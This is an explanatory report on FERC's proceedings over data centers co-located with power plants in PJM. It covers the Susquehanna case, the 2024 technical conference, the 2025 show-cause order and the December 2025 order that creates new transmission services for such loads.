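# FERC's Proceedings on Data Centers Co-Located with Power Plants in PJM

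## How co-location works, and the November 2024 technical conference

PJM Interconnection (PJM) operates the largest electricity grid in the United States, across 13 states and Washington, D.C. It runs the wholesale markets where generators sell electricity and directs power over high-voltage lines, all of which belong to utilities known as transmission owners. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a five-member agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and therefore PJM.

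Some data-center companies wanted to connect directly to a power plant instead of to the grid beside it. PJM's rules were unclear about what these companies should pay for the grid and when they could draw power from it, and FERC faced these questions from 2024. It held a conference on the subject in November 2024, opened a formal case in February 2025, ordered new kinds of transmission service in December 2025 and set many of their terms in June 2026.

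### Federal and state authority

PJM's tariff is the set of prices and rules under which it serves customers, and FERC must approve it. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator proposes a change and must show that the result is "just and reasonable". FERC then accepts the filing, rejects it or sends it to a hearing. Under section 206, FERC examines a rule already in force, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. If it finds the rule unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, it sets the replacement itself.

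Federal authority ends, roughly, at the retail sale, meaning the sale to whoever finally uses the power. FERC oversees a generator's connection to the interstate grid and the transmission service that customers take, while states decide how the costs reach individual retail customers, according to the law firm Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. When a data center buys from the plant next door, the purchase is a retail sale, but the plant's grid connection is under federal authority. State law also varies. Some states let customers choose a supplier, and others give one utility an exclusive right, or franchise, to serve an area. Commissioner Mark Christie suggested at the conference that a direct sale from plant to data center might violate such a franchise, according to *First Look* (Forshay, Kalpin and colleagues, 2024).

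### Behind the meter

A power plant connects to the grid at a point of interconnection. Co-located load is a customer, such as a data center, physically connected to the plant's facilities on the plant's side of that point. The load and its generator form a co-location arrangement.

Bresler (2024), in *Overview of Large Co-Located Load Issues*, a statement he wrote for the conference as PJM's executive vice president for markets and strategy, compares two arrangements that can look alike but work differently. A data center "in front of the meter" may be on the plant's site, but electrically it is an ordinary grid customer. If the plant shuts down, the data center keeps running on power from elsewhere on the grid. PJM includes it in forecasts and plans the grid to serve it. When a data center is "behind the meter," the plant alone supplies it. If the generator is lost, protective equipment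 detects this and disconnects the data center before it can draw power from the grid. The data center then runs on backup generators or loses power. PJM does not plan the grid to serve such a load.

Even so, the plant stays synchronized with the grid, running in step with every other generator on it. If the grid became unstable, the plant could not keep supplying the data center. Bresler concluded from this that the data center benefits from the grid even when it draws no power from it.

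Speed was one attraction for developers. Bresler described a perception in the industry that the behind-the-meter route led to earlier operation, and it's easy to see why: the plant already exists and already has its grid connection. Money was another. Under PJM's rules at the time, neither the generator nor a load of this kind paid transmission or ancillary service charges. (Ancillary services keep the grid working from moment to moment. They include regulation, which balances supply and demand, and black start, which restarts the system after a blackout.)

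People in the industry disagreed about which motive mattered more. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, said the core benefit of co-location was avoiding state and federal regulation and the charges that come with it, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). Brian George of Google told the conference that co-location was a response to inadequate power supply and was "not driven by the need to avoid" grid upgrades, the trade publication Utility Dive reported.

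### How customers pay for transmission

The standard service in PJM is Network Integration Transmission Service, or network service. The customer, usually a utility or other supplier acting for many homes and businesses, names the loads it serves and the power plants it will use. PJM must then plan the grid for those loads. According to FERC's summary of the tariff, the customer's charge depends on how much power its loads draw when demand in their local pricing zone peaks for the year. The alternative is point-to-point service, which reserves the right to move power between stated places.

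How PJM counts a load with an on-site generator therefore matters. Gross demand is all the power the load consumes, and net demand is what remains after subtracting the generator's output. PJM rules dating from 2004 let customers with on-site generation pay based on net demand.

In this hypothetical example, a zone's transmission lines cost $500 million a year. A data center there uses 500 MW, 400 MW of it from an on-site generator, and the zone's other customers draw 9,500 MW at the peak. In the last row of the table, the generator instead supplies all 500 MW and the load does not take network service.

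| Treatment of the data center | Its share of the peak | It pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross demand | 500 of 10,000 MW | $25 million | $475 million |
| Net demand | 100 of 9,600 MW | $5.2 million | $494.8 million |
| Outside network service | 0 of 9,500 MW | nothing | $500 million |

The lines cost $500 million in every row. Whether other customers are harmed in the last row depends on what the data center would have done otherwise. If it would have joined the grid and paid on gross demand, they are $25 million worse off. If it would have gone to another region, they lose nothing, as long as it causes no new costs. Much of the dispute over co-location is about which comparison is right.

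### The Susquehanna case

The dispute first escalated at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, with two reactors of 1,260 MW each. Talen Energy, an independent power producer, owns most of the plant. In March 2024 Talen announced the sale of the adjoining data-center campus to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, which planned 960 MW of data centers there (World Nuclear News, *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*).

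A contract among PJM, the plant and the local transmission owner, PPL Electric Utilities, governs the plant's connection. An uncontested amendment in 2023 allowed up to 150 MW of load behind each reactor, 300 MW in all. In June 2024 PJM filed another amendment under section 205 to raise the total to 480 MW. PJM analyzes changes to existing generators in what it calls a necessary study, and its study of the plant had found that the plant could divert 480 MW without a material effect on the grid. Beyond that the grid would need upgrades, so the plant could not supply Amazon's full 960 MW until they were made.

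Two large utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), protested. They expected many similar contracts to follow, each taking a plant's capacity out of PJM's market to serve a customer who used the grid without paying for it. They estimated that the cost shift at Susquehanna could reach $140 million a year. Their consultants had applied one of PPL's retail rates, including transmission, distribution and taxes, to a 480 MW load running at 98 percent of its maximum. Such a load uses about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the estimate assumes roughly $34 per megawatt-hour. Susquehanna answered that this was the revenue PPL would have collected if the data center had connected to PPL's wires. It argued that PPL had built nothing for the load, so there was no stranded expense to pass on to anyone. PPL also rejected the calculation.

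Susquehanna seems right that a forgone bill that includes distribution charges and taxes is a poor measure of harm to other customers. But part of that bill would have gone toward existing transmission lines, and other customers lose that contribution if the data center would otherwise have joined the network.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the data center used the grid. Exelon's Dave Weaver argued that its consumption would vary while nuclear plants typically hold their output steady, so other generators would have to make up the difference. Susquehanna also could not provide black start, the ability to restart without power from the grid. Constellation Energy, another owner of nuclear plants, replied that relays could fully isolate the load, and that any ancillary services went to the generator, which FERC had long chosen not to charge for them. But in November 2023, one of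 Susquehanna's reactors went down and the data center drew grid power for several hours. Susquehanna said this was inadvertent, and that it had paid for the power and since installed equipment to prevent a repeat. The incident shows that isolation, even if possible, depends on equipment working as intended.

FERC rejected the amendment on 1 November 2024 without resolving these issues. Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority in a 2–1 vote, Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, and David Rosner and Judy Chang did not participate. The majority relied on a narrow contract rule, under which anyone who wants to depart from PJM's standard interconnection agreement must show that the departure is necessary because of specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors. PJM had called Susquehanna a special case, but many of the disputed terms mirrored PJM's general guidance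 for co-located loads, and other developers wanted similar deals. The majority concluded that PJM had not shown that anything unique to the plant made the terms necessary.

Phillips thought the exception was meant for first-of-its-kind arrangements like this one. He would have approved it and required regular reports on how it worked. He also called the rejection a risk to national security, because American leadership in artificial intelligence requires data centers and the power to run them. Christie replied that the record did not prove such a danger and that approval would have set a precedent for every similar deal. Phillips had a stronger argument about the safeguards that FERC rejected. PPL had supported the amendment because, under the existing agreement, the data center could start drawing power from PPL's lines through the plant without warning if a reactor went offline. The rejection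 left the original 300 MW in place under that agreement.

FERC upheld its decision on 10 April 2025 (Nuclear News, *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again*, 2025). Talen appealed to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit and meanwhile changed its business plan. In June 2025 Talen Energy (2025) announced a contract to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW through 2042, four times the amount that FERC had refused to allow behind the meter. The existing arrangement would move in front of the meter after work on the transmission system, which Talen expected in spring 2026. Susquehanna would sell into the PJM grid, Talen would act as Amazon's retail supplier and PPL would deliver the power. PPL's president said that large customers' transmission charges help lower the transmission part of everyone else's bill (the first row of the table above). Utility Dive reported that, according to Talen,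 the new structure did not need FERC's approval. In October 2025 FERC asked the court to dismiss the appeal as moot because Talen had agreed to abandon the arrangement it was suing over (Bloomberg Law, *Updated Amazon Nuclear Power Deal Moots Lawsuit, FERC Argues*, 2025).

### The technical conference

FERC held its conference on co-location, docket AD24-11, on the day it rejected the Susquehanna amendment. FERC's *Fourth Supplemental Notice of Commissioner-Led Technical Conference* (2024) barred discussion of pending cases, so the 25 speakers debated co-location in general terms, even though the Susquehanna case raised the same issues.

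The opening panel included PJM, the grid operators for the Midwest, New York and the southern Plains, the utility AEP, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. Talen, Constellation, Vistra and LS Power represented generators on the next panel, which also included Exelon, Dominion Energy, Google, an association of industrial electricity users and PJM's market monitor. The last panel consisted of utility regulators from Pennsylvania, Indiana and the District of Columbia, a Maryland state senator, and the head of the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois, which advocates for consumers.

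Bresler gave the figure that people quoted most afterwards, which was that developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of large loads at existing generators' grid connections. He expected some of this load to appear but would not say how much. PJM's state regulators, in OPSI's *Post Technical Conference Comments of the Organization of PJM States Inc* (2024), described 8.5 GW of generation as potentially leaving the grid. They noted that PJM had added just under 2 GW of new capacity that year up to mid-September, and that its latest capacity auction, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year, had ended with only 514 MW to spare. A study request does not mean a data center will be built, so 8.5 GW is better read as a measure of interest than as a forecast, though even a tenth of it would have exceeded the 514 MW margin.

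Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester cited estimates by Joseph Bowring, the market monitor, of how co-location could raise power costs. Taking 1,000 MW of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant off the grid would have raised Maryland's capacity costs in the last auction by about $332 million, or 30 percent. Removing 10,000 MW from PJM's day-ahead energy market in 2023 would have raised costs there by up to $18 billion, or 71 percent, Utility Dive reported. These increases come from removing supply in a tight market, and a new data center of the same size on the ordinary grid would tighten that market too. Bresler made the same point, saying that the demand will exist on either side of the meter. Bowring called the co-location debate a distraction from the shortage and asked why big data centers did not bring new power plants. PJM also preferred that they bring new plants, with the load in front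 of the meter and in network service.

All the speakers on the second panel favored fair payment for grid services but disagreed about what those services were. AEP's Stacey Burbure said that anyone whose arrangement needs the transmission system to operate should pay a share of its cost. Cole Muller of Talen conceded that a co-located load would probably use ancillary services, which cost a fraction of what transmission does, but argued that transmission charges should be based on the load's net draw from the grid, according to Gibson Dunn's *FERC Technical Conference Puts Challenges of Powering Data Centers at Center Stage* (2024). Bresler agreed about ancillary services but was less definite about transmission. Utilities have traditionally measured use of the grid by the megawatts a customer takes from it, and he asked whether that measure still worked for a load that takes none but relies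 on the grid's stability.

In *R Street Testimony on Co-location of large loads with generation*, Kent Chandler (2024), a former chairman of Kentucky's utility commission, blamed the demand for co-location on slow generator connections and poor transmission planning, and saw it as a way around both. He wrote that customers should pay for the part of the network they use, and that if some escape costs they ought to bear, regulators should fix the rates instead of forcing everyone to use the network in one particular way. This is attractive in principle, but it gives FERC no method for measuring use, which was what the utilities and generators disagreed about.

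Better metering would not solve the problem of reliability. Behind-the-meter customers accept the risk of losing power when their generator fails, and their advocates argued that they should therefore be charged less. Bresler doubted that this arrangement would hold. If the data center ran artificial intelligence that officials considered vital to national security, he expected PJM to face political pressure to supply it from a grid that had not been built to serve it.

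The state officials wanted FERC to say where its authority ended and to protect households from the costs. Hester also asked it to put applications for co-located load outside network service on hold until it had issued guidance. FERC called for written comments by 9 December 2024. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought a policy statement or proposed rule unlikely before the following spring or summer. FERC acted sooner, on 20 February 2025. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2025) began a review of PJM's tariff and added to it a complaint that Constellation had brought against PJM.

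## The February 2025 show-cause order and the answers to it

Constellation had filed its complaint on 22 November 2024, three weeks after the conference. It concerned what the company called "fully isolated" co-located load, meaning a customer behind a generator's meter whose equipment physically prevents it from drawing electricity from the grid. PJM's tariff had no rules for a generator that wanted to supply such a customer. PJM had only a non-binding guidance document, published in March 2024, which recommended network service for all co-located load. Under the guidance, a load could stay outside network service if, among other conditions, the generator gave up the matching part of its right to sell capacity to PJM.

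Constellation alleged that Exelon had exploited the lack of rules to block several of its projects, even though PJM's necessary studies had found no harm to reliability. PPL, by contrast, followed the guidance. Constellation wanted FERC to write the main parts of the guidance into the tariff and resolve everything else within 90 days, according to FERC's account of the complaint.

Exelon replied that a nuclear plant serving a data center must stay connected to the grid, and that Constellation was asking for an arrangement with no network customer and therefore nobody to bill. It also called the request forced retail wheeling, in which FERC orders a utility to carry another seller's power to an end user. The Federal Power Act bars FERC from doing this. Constellation denied that it wanted such an order. It argued that a customer that doesn't use the grid owes nothing toward the cost of existing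 lines.

The Exelon utilities had also asked FERC to change the tariff's definition of network load. FERC rejected their proposal on 20 February 2025, the day it opened its review of the tariff. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Institutes Show Cause Proceeding on Co-Location Issues in PJM* (2025) explains that the utilities may file changes to their own revenue requirements, the sums they collect for their wires, but the definition applies throughout PJM and only PJM may propose to change it. As in the Susquehanna case, FERC did not decide what a co-located load should pay.

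### What FERC ordered

The review, docket EL25-49, included Constellation's complaint and the record of the technical conference. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear and consistent rates and terms for co-location. It gave PJM and the transmission owners 30 days to either show why the existing tariff was lawful or explain what changes would fix it. Others then had 30 days to respond. FERC also set two dates from which it could later order refunds, the earlier being the day Constellation filed its complaint.

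FERC's main concern was cost causation, the principle that charges must roughly match the costs a customer causes or the benefits it receives. Without rules, a data center might use the grid without paying for it. FERC also saw a risk of discrimination in how differently PPL and Exelon treated generators, which it attributed to the transmission owners rather than to PJM. It also doubted that the necessary study covered enough of the grid. If the study missed effects elsewhere, the parties to a co-location arrangement could avoid paying for network upgrades, the new or stronger transmission equipment that the arrangement required.

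On reliability, FERC relied heavily on PPL, which had already warned of the danger at Susquehanna that a data center could suddenly draw on the grid if its plant shut down. PPL added that operators may see an unmetered data center only as lower output from the plant, and that they could not shed the load because nobody had modeled it. FERC also cited the market monitor's estimate that if the 2,500 MW Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had stayed out of the capacity market, PJM would have missed its reserve requirement and the price would have hit its maximum. FERC accepted that any large new load tightens supply, but co-location might do so faster, because a data center can connect to an existing plant sooner than anyone can build a replacement.

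FERC did not adopt PJM's view that network service suits every co-located load. It did not think the record clearly showed that such service would match costs to benefits in all cases. It asked 38 questions, including whether a new kind of transmission service was warranted, what equipment would ensure that a load never took transmission service, and whether plants that consumers had paid for under regulated rates could fairly be devoted to one or a few large customers.

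It also confirmed that the states' authority over retail sales applies wherever the data center connects. FERC did not decide whether a load that is linked to the interstate grid only through its generator is itself connected to that grid.

### PJM's eight routes

PJM answered on 24 March 2025 that its tariff was lawful and was not unjust merely because it lacked a route suited to one business goal. It nevertheless described eight routes to co-location, saying that three already existed and five would be new. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding*, issued in December 2025, summarizes these routes and the other parties' answers.

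| What the route does | Arrangement | PJM's view |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ordinary network service | The load has its own connection to the grid | Supports |
| Uses ordinary network service | The load shares the generator's connection but has a separate meter | Supports |
| Reduces the bill to net demand | The load takes network service and subtracts the generator's output | Opposes |
| Avoids network service | Protection equipment stops the load from drawing grid power | Opposes |
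| Avoids network service | The same, except that the load may take backup power when PJM permits | Opposes |
| Eases the supply shortage | A network load brings generation, which might get faster processing | Supports |
| Eases the supply shortage | A load connects sooner, pays no capacity costs and accepts curtailment until supply catches up | Supports |
| Eases the supply shortage | A network load offers to cut its consumption when supply is tight | Supports |

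Every option PJM supported put the load in network service without netting. PJM explained that the 2004 netting rules had served fairly small loads. A data center that got all its power from the plant next door would net to zero and pay nothing, even though it appeared to need load following (the continual matching of supply to its consumption) and black start. These services, PJM wrote, "pass through transmission lines, not the air." Under these rules, PJM also doesn't carry reserves or plan for load that on-site generation serves.

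PJM objected to protection equipment partly because it had seen such schemes fail, with the load then taking power from the grid. The few on its system might be tolerable, but the risk would grow with the number and size of the data centers relying on them. Allowing backup power by permission would require operators to make more case-by-case decisions in real time.

PJM conceded that it might be an open question what level of network charges, "if any", certain arrangements should pay. It withdrew its guidance document and asked FERC for principles that PJM could turn into a section 205 filing, which would have let PJM draft the rules instead of FERC. The American Council on Renewable Energy (ACORE) supported the request, especially for loads that bring their own generation.

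### Can a synchronized load be isolated?

"Fully isolated" can mean that no power flows from the grid to the data center, or that the data center doesn't depend on the grid. The parties often argued past each other because they meant different things by the term.

On the flow of power, Constellation said that every part of its protection scheme had a backup, and that PJM doesn't require upgrades elsewhere on the grid to guard against a third failure in a row. It argued that demanding more of co-located load would be discriminatory. Vistra added that the industry commonly uses such schemes under a national reliability standard, and suggested penalties for any load that drew power by mistake. These are reasonable answers to the failure of a single scheme, but they are weaker against PJM's concern about many large ones. The research group RMI also pointed out that the necessary study doesn't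 assess the protection equipment. A tariff could require that assessment, though, so the gap alone is not a reason to forbid the arrangement.

A promise never to use the grid may also be hard to keep for legal reasons. PPL said that under Pennsylvania law it cannot refuse backup service to a customer who properly requests it. Most of the utilities, filing jointly as the Indicated Transmission Owners, argued that a data center's contract to stop drawing power binds only the company that signs it. They said they had to plan for any load the grid was able to serve.

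PJM said that co-located data centers depend on the rest of the grid to balance brief but routine mismatches, which occur when a plant's output dips or a data center's consumption jumps. The transmission owners concluded that a load takes no grid service only if it is on a true electrical island, where neither it nor its generator is connected to the grid. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), which buys transmission service for its members, added that developers avoid such islands because they need the grid. NOVEC's argument is good but not conclusive, since a plant's owner may also want the connection in order to sell the rest of its output.

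Constellation didn't deny that the plant benefits from the grid, but it repeated its argument from the Susquehanna case that ancillary services go to the generator, not the data center. In its December 2024 comments, which FERC also summarized, it had argued that PJM buys a fixed amount of regulation, so an isolated load doesn't increase the purchase. It said such a load also doesn't increase the reserves PJM holds unless its generator is the largest single unit the grid could lose, and that a data center behind the plant doesn't raise the cost of black start.

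A co-located load can be isolated from grid power deliveries, as long as its equipment works, and still depend on the grid. That dependence does not by itself mean the load should pay a full network charge. Cost causation covers both the costs a customer causes and the benefits it receives. Constellation has the better case on added costs, at least for ancillary services, while the transmission owners have the better case on benefits.

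The text of the tariff didn't settle the matter either. The transmission owners cited a FERC ruling from the 1990s that transmission customers with generation behind the meter must choose between network and point-to-point service. They also cited PJM's reliability agreement, which requires anyone serving end users to arrange one or the other. Constellation argued that an isolated load is not a transmission customer. The tariff defines network load as load that a customer designates, and requires a customer who leaves some load out to arrange whatever point-to-point service "may be necessary" for it, which left open the disputed question of whether any service was necessary.

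### What the estimates measure

The transmission owners estimated that a 480 MW load of this kind in Commonwealth Edison's territory in northern Illinois would avoid about $121 million a year in charges if it stayed outside network service, according to FERC's summary. A representative household's annual bill would then be $25.57, or 1.53 percent, higher than if the load had paid its share.

That comes to about $252,000 a year for each megawatt. The estimate assumes that the data center would otherwise have become an ordinary customer of the same utility. For a new data center, the $25.57 is therefore mostly a saving the household misses rather than an increase in its current bill. The estimate also leaves out whatever the utility would have spent to serve the load. The Illinois Attorney General's Office had noted that four of Constellation's nuclear plants in this territory could not be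 dedicated to co-located load before 2027, when their state subsidies expire.

Constellation, by contrast, expected integrating a 1,000 MW load to cost about $126 million, which all transmission customers would share if every large load had to take network service. This appears to be a one-time cost of new equipment, at $126,000 per megawatt. The estimate assumes that the grid needs upgrades to give the load firm service, and that other customers would avoid this expense if the load were isolated or willing to stop drawing power. It excludes what the data center would pay once connected.

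Both figures could be correct, because one is annual revenue that other customers forgo and the other is a construction cost that they might avoid. At the transmission owners' rate, a 1,000 MW load would pay about $252 million a year, twice Constellation's whole integration cost. The comparison is rough, because the transmission owners' figure covers one utility and seems to include distribution charges, but it suggests that other customers would gain if the data center joined the network.

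The transmission owners' $121 million is a fair measure of other customers' loss only from the date when the data center would otherwise have connected to the grid. Some commenters said that data centers could wait seven to ten years for a connection, and a data center contributes nothing while it waits. If co-location lets it run during those years without adding costs, other customers lose little at first.

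### Constellation's alternative

Constellation proposed to let co-located loads choose among three kinds of service:

- Firm network service, with the charge based on gross or net demand depending on the arrangement.
- A service contingent on the generator. The load would pay no network charge but would pay for any upgrades it made necessary. It might also buy grid power when there was some to spare, at the local market price plus a discounted transmission charge.
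- An interruptible service, also at a discount, which would end when the upgrades for firm service were complete.

The interruptible service resembled PJM's idea of connecting loads early, except that PJM's version would have lasted until the generation shortage ended. Constellation cited a study that found PJM could add nearly 18 GW of new load without expanding capacity if that load curtailed 0.5 percent of its annual consumption. For loads paying on net demand, Constellation suggested a standby charge as a minimum, because the grid must be able to serve them even if they draw nothing at the peak.

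The transmission owners objected that the discounts would be discriminatory, because all other customers pay toward the full cost of the existing grid whether or not they use it at peak times. This objection is stronger against the contingent service, which has no end date, than against the interruptible service, where the customer gets worse service for a time and then pays in full.

### Divisions over net charging

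The transmission owners were divided. Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), the New Jersey utility, said that co-located loads affect the grid no differently from customers who already have on-site generation. It wanted charges based on actual use, with the same netting those customers receive. AES Ohio also favored charging for net use and thought that new forms of service might be reasonable. PPL disagreed, saying that a generator added at an existing customer's site differs "both in kind and degree" from a load added behind an existing power plant.

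NOVEC gave the best reason for such a distinction. Customers with on-site generation had usually built or bought it to supply themselves, whereas a data center attached to an existing plant takes power that other customers had been using. That matters for the supply of generation, but it is less clearly a reason for different transmission charges, which pay for wires. Constellation argued that neither size nor any physical difference justified charging the two groups differently. Industrial customers supported netting too. American Municipal Power, which represents municipal utilities, wanted to keep netting for those who already had it but opposed extending it to co-located load.

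The generators made some concessions on ancillary (support) services. Talen still thought that a load should not pay for what it doesn't use, but "in the interest of compromise" it accepted charges for certain ancillary services. Constellation acknowledged that co-located loads could benefit from some of these services, and said the netting rules could require them to pay for reserves and ancillary services. Vistra supported charging for services that the load used, possibly including regulation, but not for black start or for reactive power, which keeps voltage steady. On black start, it argued that disconnecting big loads makes restarting the grid easier.

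### Data-center companies, states and consumers

The Data Center Coalition wanted its members to keep the option of locating behind the meter. It said putting every load in network service could disrupt commercial arrangements and allocate costs wrongly. It also asked PJM to disclose which large loads had prompted local transmission projects, and to count data centers in its forecasts only if financial or other commitments backed them.

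FERC's summary of the 2025 answers cites no separate filing by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Amazon and Google had commented in December 2024, after the conference. According to FERC, Amazon argued that loads served behind the meter take no transmission service and should not pay network charges, and that co-location was quicker and cheaper for all ratepayers. Google put more weight on supply, saying that the promise of co-location "rests on matching new load with new generation". It also suggested requiring large loads to make financial commitments so that utilities would not build for speculative requests.

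State regulators were skeptical of isolation. The Organization of PJM States urged FERC not to accept the idea without a comprehensive showing that a load could never receive grid services or affect other customers' transmission rates. Pennsylvania's commission went further and treated service from a grid-connected generator as prima facie evidence that the load was network load. It also complained that regulators sometimes first learned of an arrangement from a FERC filing, although it could have the same effects as a plant's retirement, which requires public notice.

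Consumer advocates from several states agreed that a physically connected load cannot be fully isolated. They feared that services tailored to particular loads would cause more litigation. They also feared that moving existing plants to co-location would worsen the shortage faster than ordinary connections would. Vistra thought the capacity market would have ample time to respond.

PJM's market monitor opposed any preference for large loads and had said in December 2024 that they should pay based on their gross demand. It supported faster connection for a load with matching new generation if the load connected directly to the grid and the generator sold its capacity to PJM. This would give developers some of the speed they wanted without removing a plant from the common supply.

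The parties split along similar lines on the question about plants built under regulated rates. NOVEC argued that customers had paid for the nuclear plants and borne the risks of building them, so it would be unfair to reserve what remained for one private buyer. Constellation answered that customers had paid for electricity, not for the plants, and now bore none of the risk of owning them.

On 22 April 2025 Constellation, three other power producers and two trade groups asked FERC to suspend the case for 90 days for settlement talks. PJM (2025) opposed this, noting that at least one of them had earlier opposed a much shorter delay. Constellation had opposed PJM's request for more time to answer Constellation's complaint. By 21 November Constellation was asking FERC to hurry. The Indicated Transmission Owners replied that FERC should first deal with the national proposal on large loads that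 the energy secretary had sent it in October. FERC ruled on PJM's tariff on 18 December.

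## The December 2025 order creating new transmission services

FERC decided that every co-located load must have a transmission customer as long as its power plant is connected to the grid, but that this customer does not have to buy network service. PJM and most of the utilities had wanted network service for all such loads, while Constellation's complaint had sought to keep isolated loads out of transmission service altogether. All five commissioners voted for the order. FERC left the prices and many of the terms of the new services to a paper hearing, in which the parties argue through written briefs.

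### What was wrong with the tariff

FERC finalized its preliminary finding that PJM's tariff was unclear. A generator that wanted to serve a data center could not tell from the tariff what steps to take, and transmission owners had treated similar projects differently. PJM also had no way to deal with a data center that drew grid power when nobody had arranged transmission service for it. PJM had argued that its tariff already permitted co-location, but FERC noted that PJM had also conceded that "clarifications and enhancements could well be in order."

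FERC's second objection was that PJM offered no service suited to customers willing to limit their use of the grid. Network service requires building the grid for a data center's full demand. If the data center can reliably limit its withdrawals, this may waste money, and other customers would bear part of the cost. The evidence that data centers can reliably limit their withdrawals was mixed. A Constellation witness who had once directed PJM's transmission planning testified that automatic protection schemes were in regular use on the PJM grid and commonly worked. PJM said it had seen them fail. FERC allowed the new services to depend on these schemes and ordered penalties for loads that draw too much power when one fails.

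The third finding concerned the 2004 behind-the-meter generation rules, which put no limit on how much load a customer may net. FERC had approved them partly because they would encourage customers to use the grid less when supply was short. It now accepted PJM's argument that the rules were unsuited to large data centers, which PJM would have to serve without having planned for them if the on-site generator failed. FERC concluded that netting by large loads endangers reliability and shifts costs to other customers. It applied the finding to all network load, including factories and other customers not involved in co-location.

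### Why a load that draws nothing must pay

A data center that never takes power from the grid must still pay for regulation and black start service based on its gross demand. FERC requires this because the data center and its plant are synchronized with the grid.

FERC's reasoning on regulation was close to PJM's. When a data center's consumption rises, the plant supplying it sends less power to the grid. Other generators must cover these swings within the five-minute intervals of PJM's energy market, even if the data center draws no power from the grid.

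Many power plants cannot restart after a blackout without outside power. Those that can must still coordinate with PJM while they are connected to the grid, or they could damage other equipment. FERC therefore reasoned that a co-located load benefits from black start service, which restores the grid, much as an ordinary network customer does.

FERC's ruling on regulation is stronger than its ruling on black start, because it identified something the data center does that other generators must correct. FERC did not answer Constellation's argument that PJM buys a fixed amount of regulation anyway, but a customer can owe a share of a service it uses without increasing the total cost. FERC also did not address Vistra's point about black start, that disconnecting large loads makes a restart easier.

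Constellation had already offered to accept ancillary service charges, calling them a "peripheral issue." These charges are small compared with the cost of transmission. In a separate statement, Commissioner Judy Chang cited the market monitor's figures for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, which showed average costs of $159 million for regulation, $47.5 million for black start, and $10.81 billion for transmission. Regulation and black start together therefore cost about 2 percent as much as transmission. Chang wanted a minimum transmission charge as well as the ancillary service charges, since a data center that paid only for regulation and black start would contribute nothing to building or maintaining the lines. FERC left that question for the paper hearing.

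### The services

A co-located load's customer can choose among network service and three new services. FERC's fact sheet and the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* count these as four options, but the order lists three because it treats interim network service as a step toward network service.

| Service | Who may take it | What the customer may draw | What PJM plans for | When PJM may curtail it |
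|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | The customer for any co-located load | The whole load's needs, at any time | The whole load | On the same terms as other firm service |
| Interim network service | A customer that has requested network service and is waiting for upgrades | Whatever PJM finds it can supply reliably | The upgrades for full service, but no generating capacity yet | Before firm customers, ahead of an emergency |
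| Firm contract demand | The customer for a load that can limit its withdrawals | Up to a reserved number of megawatts | The reserved amount | On the same terms as other firm service, up to the reserved amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | The customer for a load that can limit or prevent its withdrawals | A reserved amount, when the grid has room | Nothing | Before firm customers, in an emergency |

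In his own statement, Commissioner David Rosner gave the example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a new 900 MW generator. With network service, the data center would pay for transmission on all 1,000 MW. With firm contract demand, it could reserve 100 MW and get the other 900 MW from the generator. PJM would plan the grid and secure generating capacity for only 100 MW. The data center would pay for transmission and capacity on that amount, but for regulation and black start on the full 1,000 MW. If the generator failed, the data center would have to cut its consumption to 100 MW or find another source on its site.

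The 1,000 MW data center could also use non-firm contract demand, for example during scheduled maintenance at the generator. Customers reserve this service for periods from an hour to a month and pay no capacity charge. They can combine it with firm contract demand, so the data center might hold 100 MW of firm service and request more when the grid has spare capacity. A load that will never draw grid power, such as Constellation's "fully isolated" load, must now take the non-firm service at 0 MW.

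Both contract demand services are permanent alternatives to network service. To qualify, the data center needs a meter separate from the generator's and equipment that can hold its withdrawals to the agreed limit. FERC calls this equipment a special protection scheme.

Firm contract demand resembles the net billing that FERC had just refused to allow for co-located loads in network service. FERC distinguished the two by citing its open-access rules of the 1990s, when it rejected "split" systems in which a customer served one load partly from the network and partly from its own generator. Such a customer could run its generator during the monthly peaks that set its bill and use the grid more heavily the rest of the time. A customer with 100 MW of firm contract demand pays for 100 MW whatever it uses and has no right to more, so it gains nothing by timing its withdrawals. This is a good answer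 to the problem of gaming, but it doesn't establish that a charge on 100 MW covers the value of staying synchronized with the grid, which was Chang's concern.

FERC also wanted to stop customers from switching between firm and non-firm service based on the price of capacity, which PJM typically buys three years ahead. It set a minimum term of one year for firm contract demand and asked for proposals on how long customers should have to stay and how much notice they should give.

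Interim network service is for data centers that want full service but would otherwise have to wait for it. The customer pays the network rate from the start but no capacity charge, because PJM buys no capacity for a load it can interrupt. During a curtailment, the data center may still be able to run on its own generator. PJM had suggested that a similar service continue until there was enough generation for the new load. FERC called that "too broad" and required the service to end when the network upgrades are complete. A data center could therefore become a firm customer while the region was still short of power plants.

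### Duties on generators

FERC required every generator that already serves a co-located load or wants to serve one to name an eligible customer, the party that takes transmission service on the load's behalf and pays for it. This could be a utility, a company set up for the purpose or, where state law allows, the data center itself. A generator can avoid the requirement only by disconnecting the plant from the PJM grid and running it with the data center as an electrical island. The rule also addresses much of PPL's earlier concern about unmetered data centers that operators could not see, since PJM will know of each load and who is responsible for it.

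The owner of an existing plant must also go through a necessary study and pay the full cost of any network upgrades that the change requires. The plant can't start serving the data center until the upgrades, metering and protection schemes are in service. PJM said it already followed this practice, but FERC could not find the requirement in the tariff. FERC also told PJM to describe the scope of the study and the information that generators must supply. In reply to RMI, FERC clarified that the study covers protection schemes.

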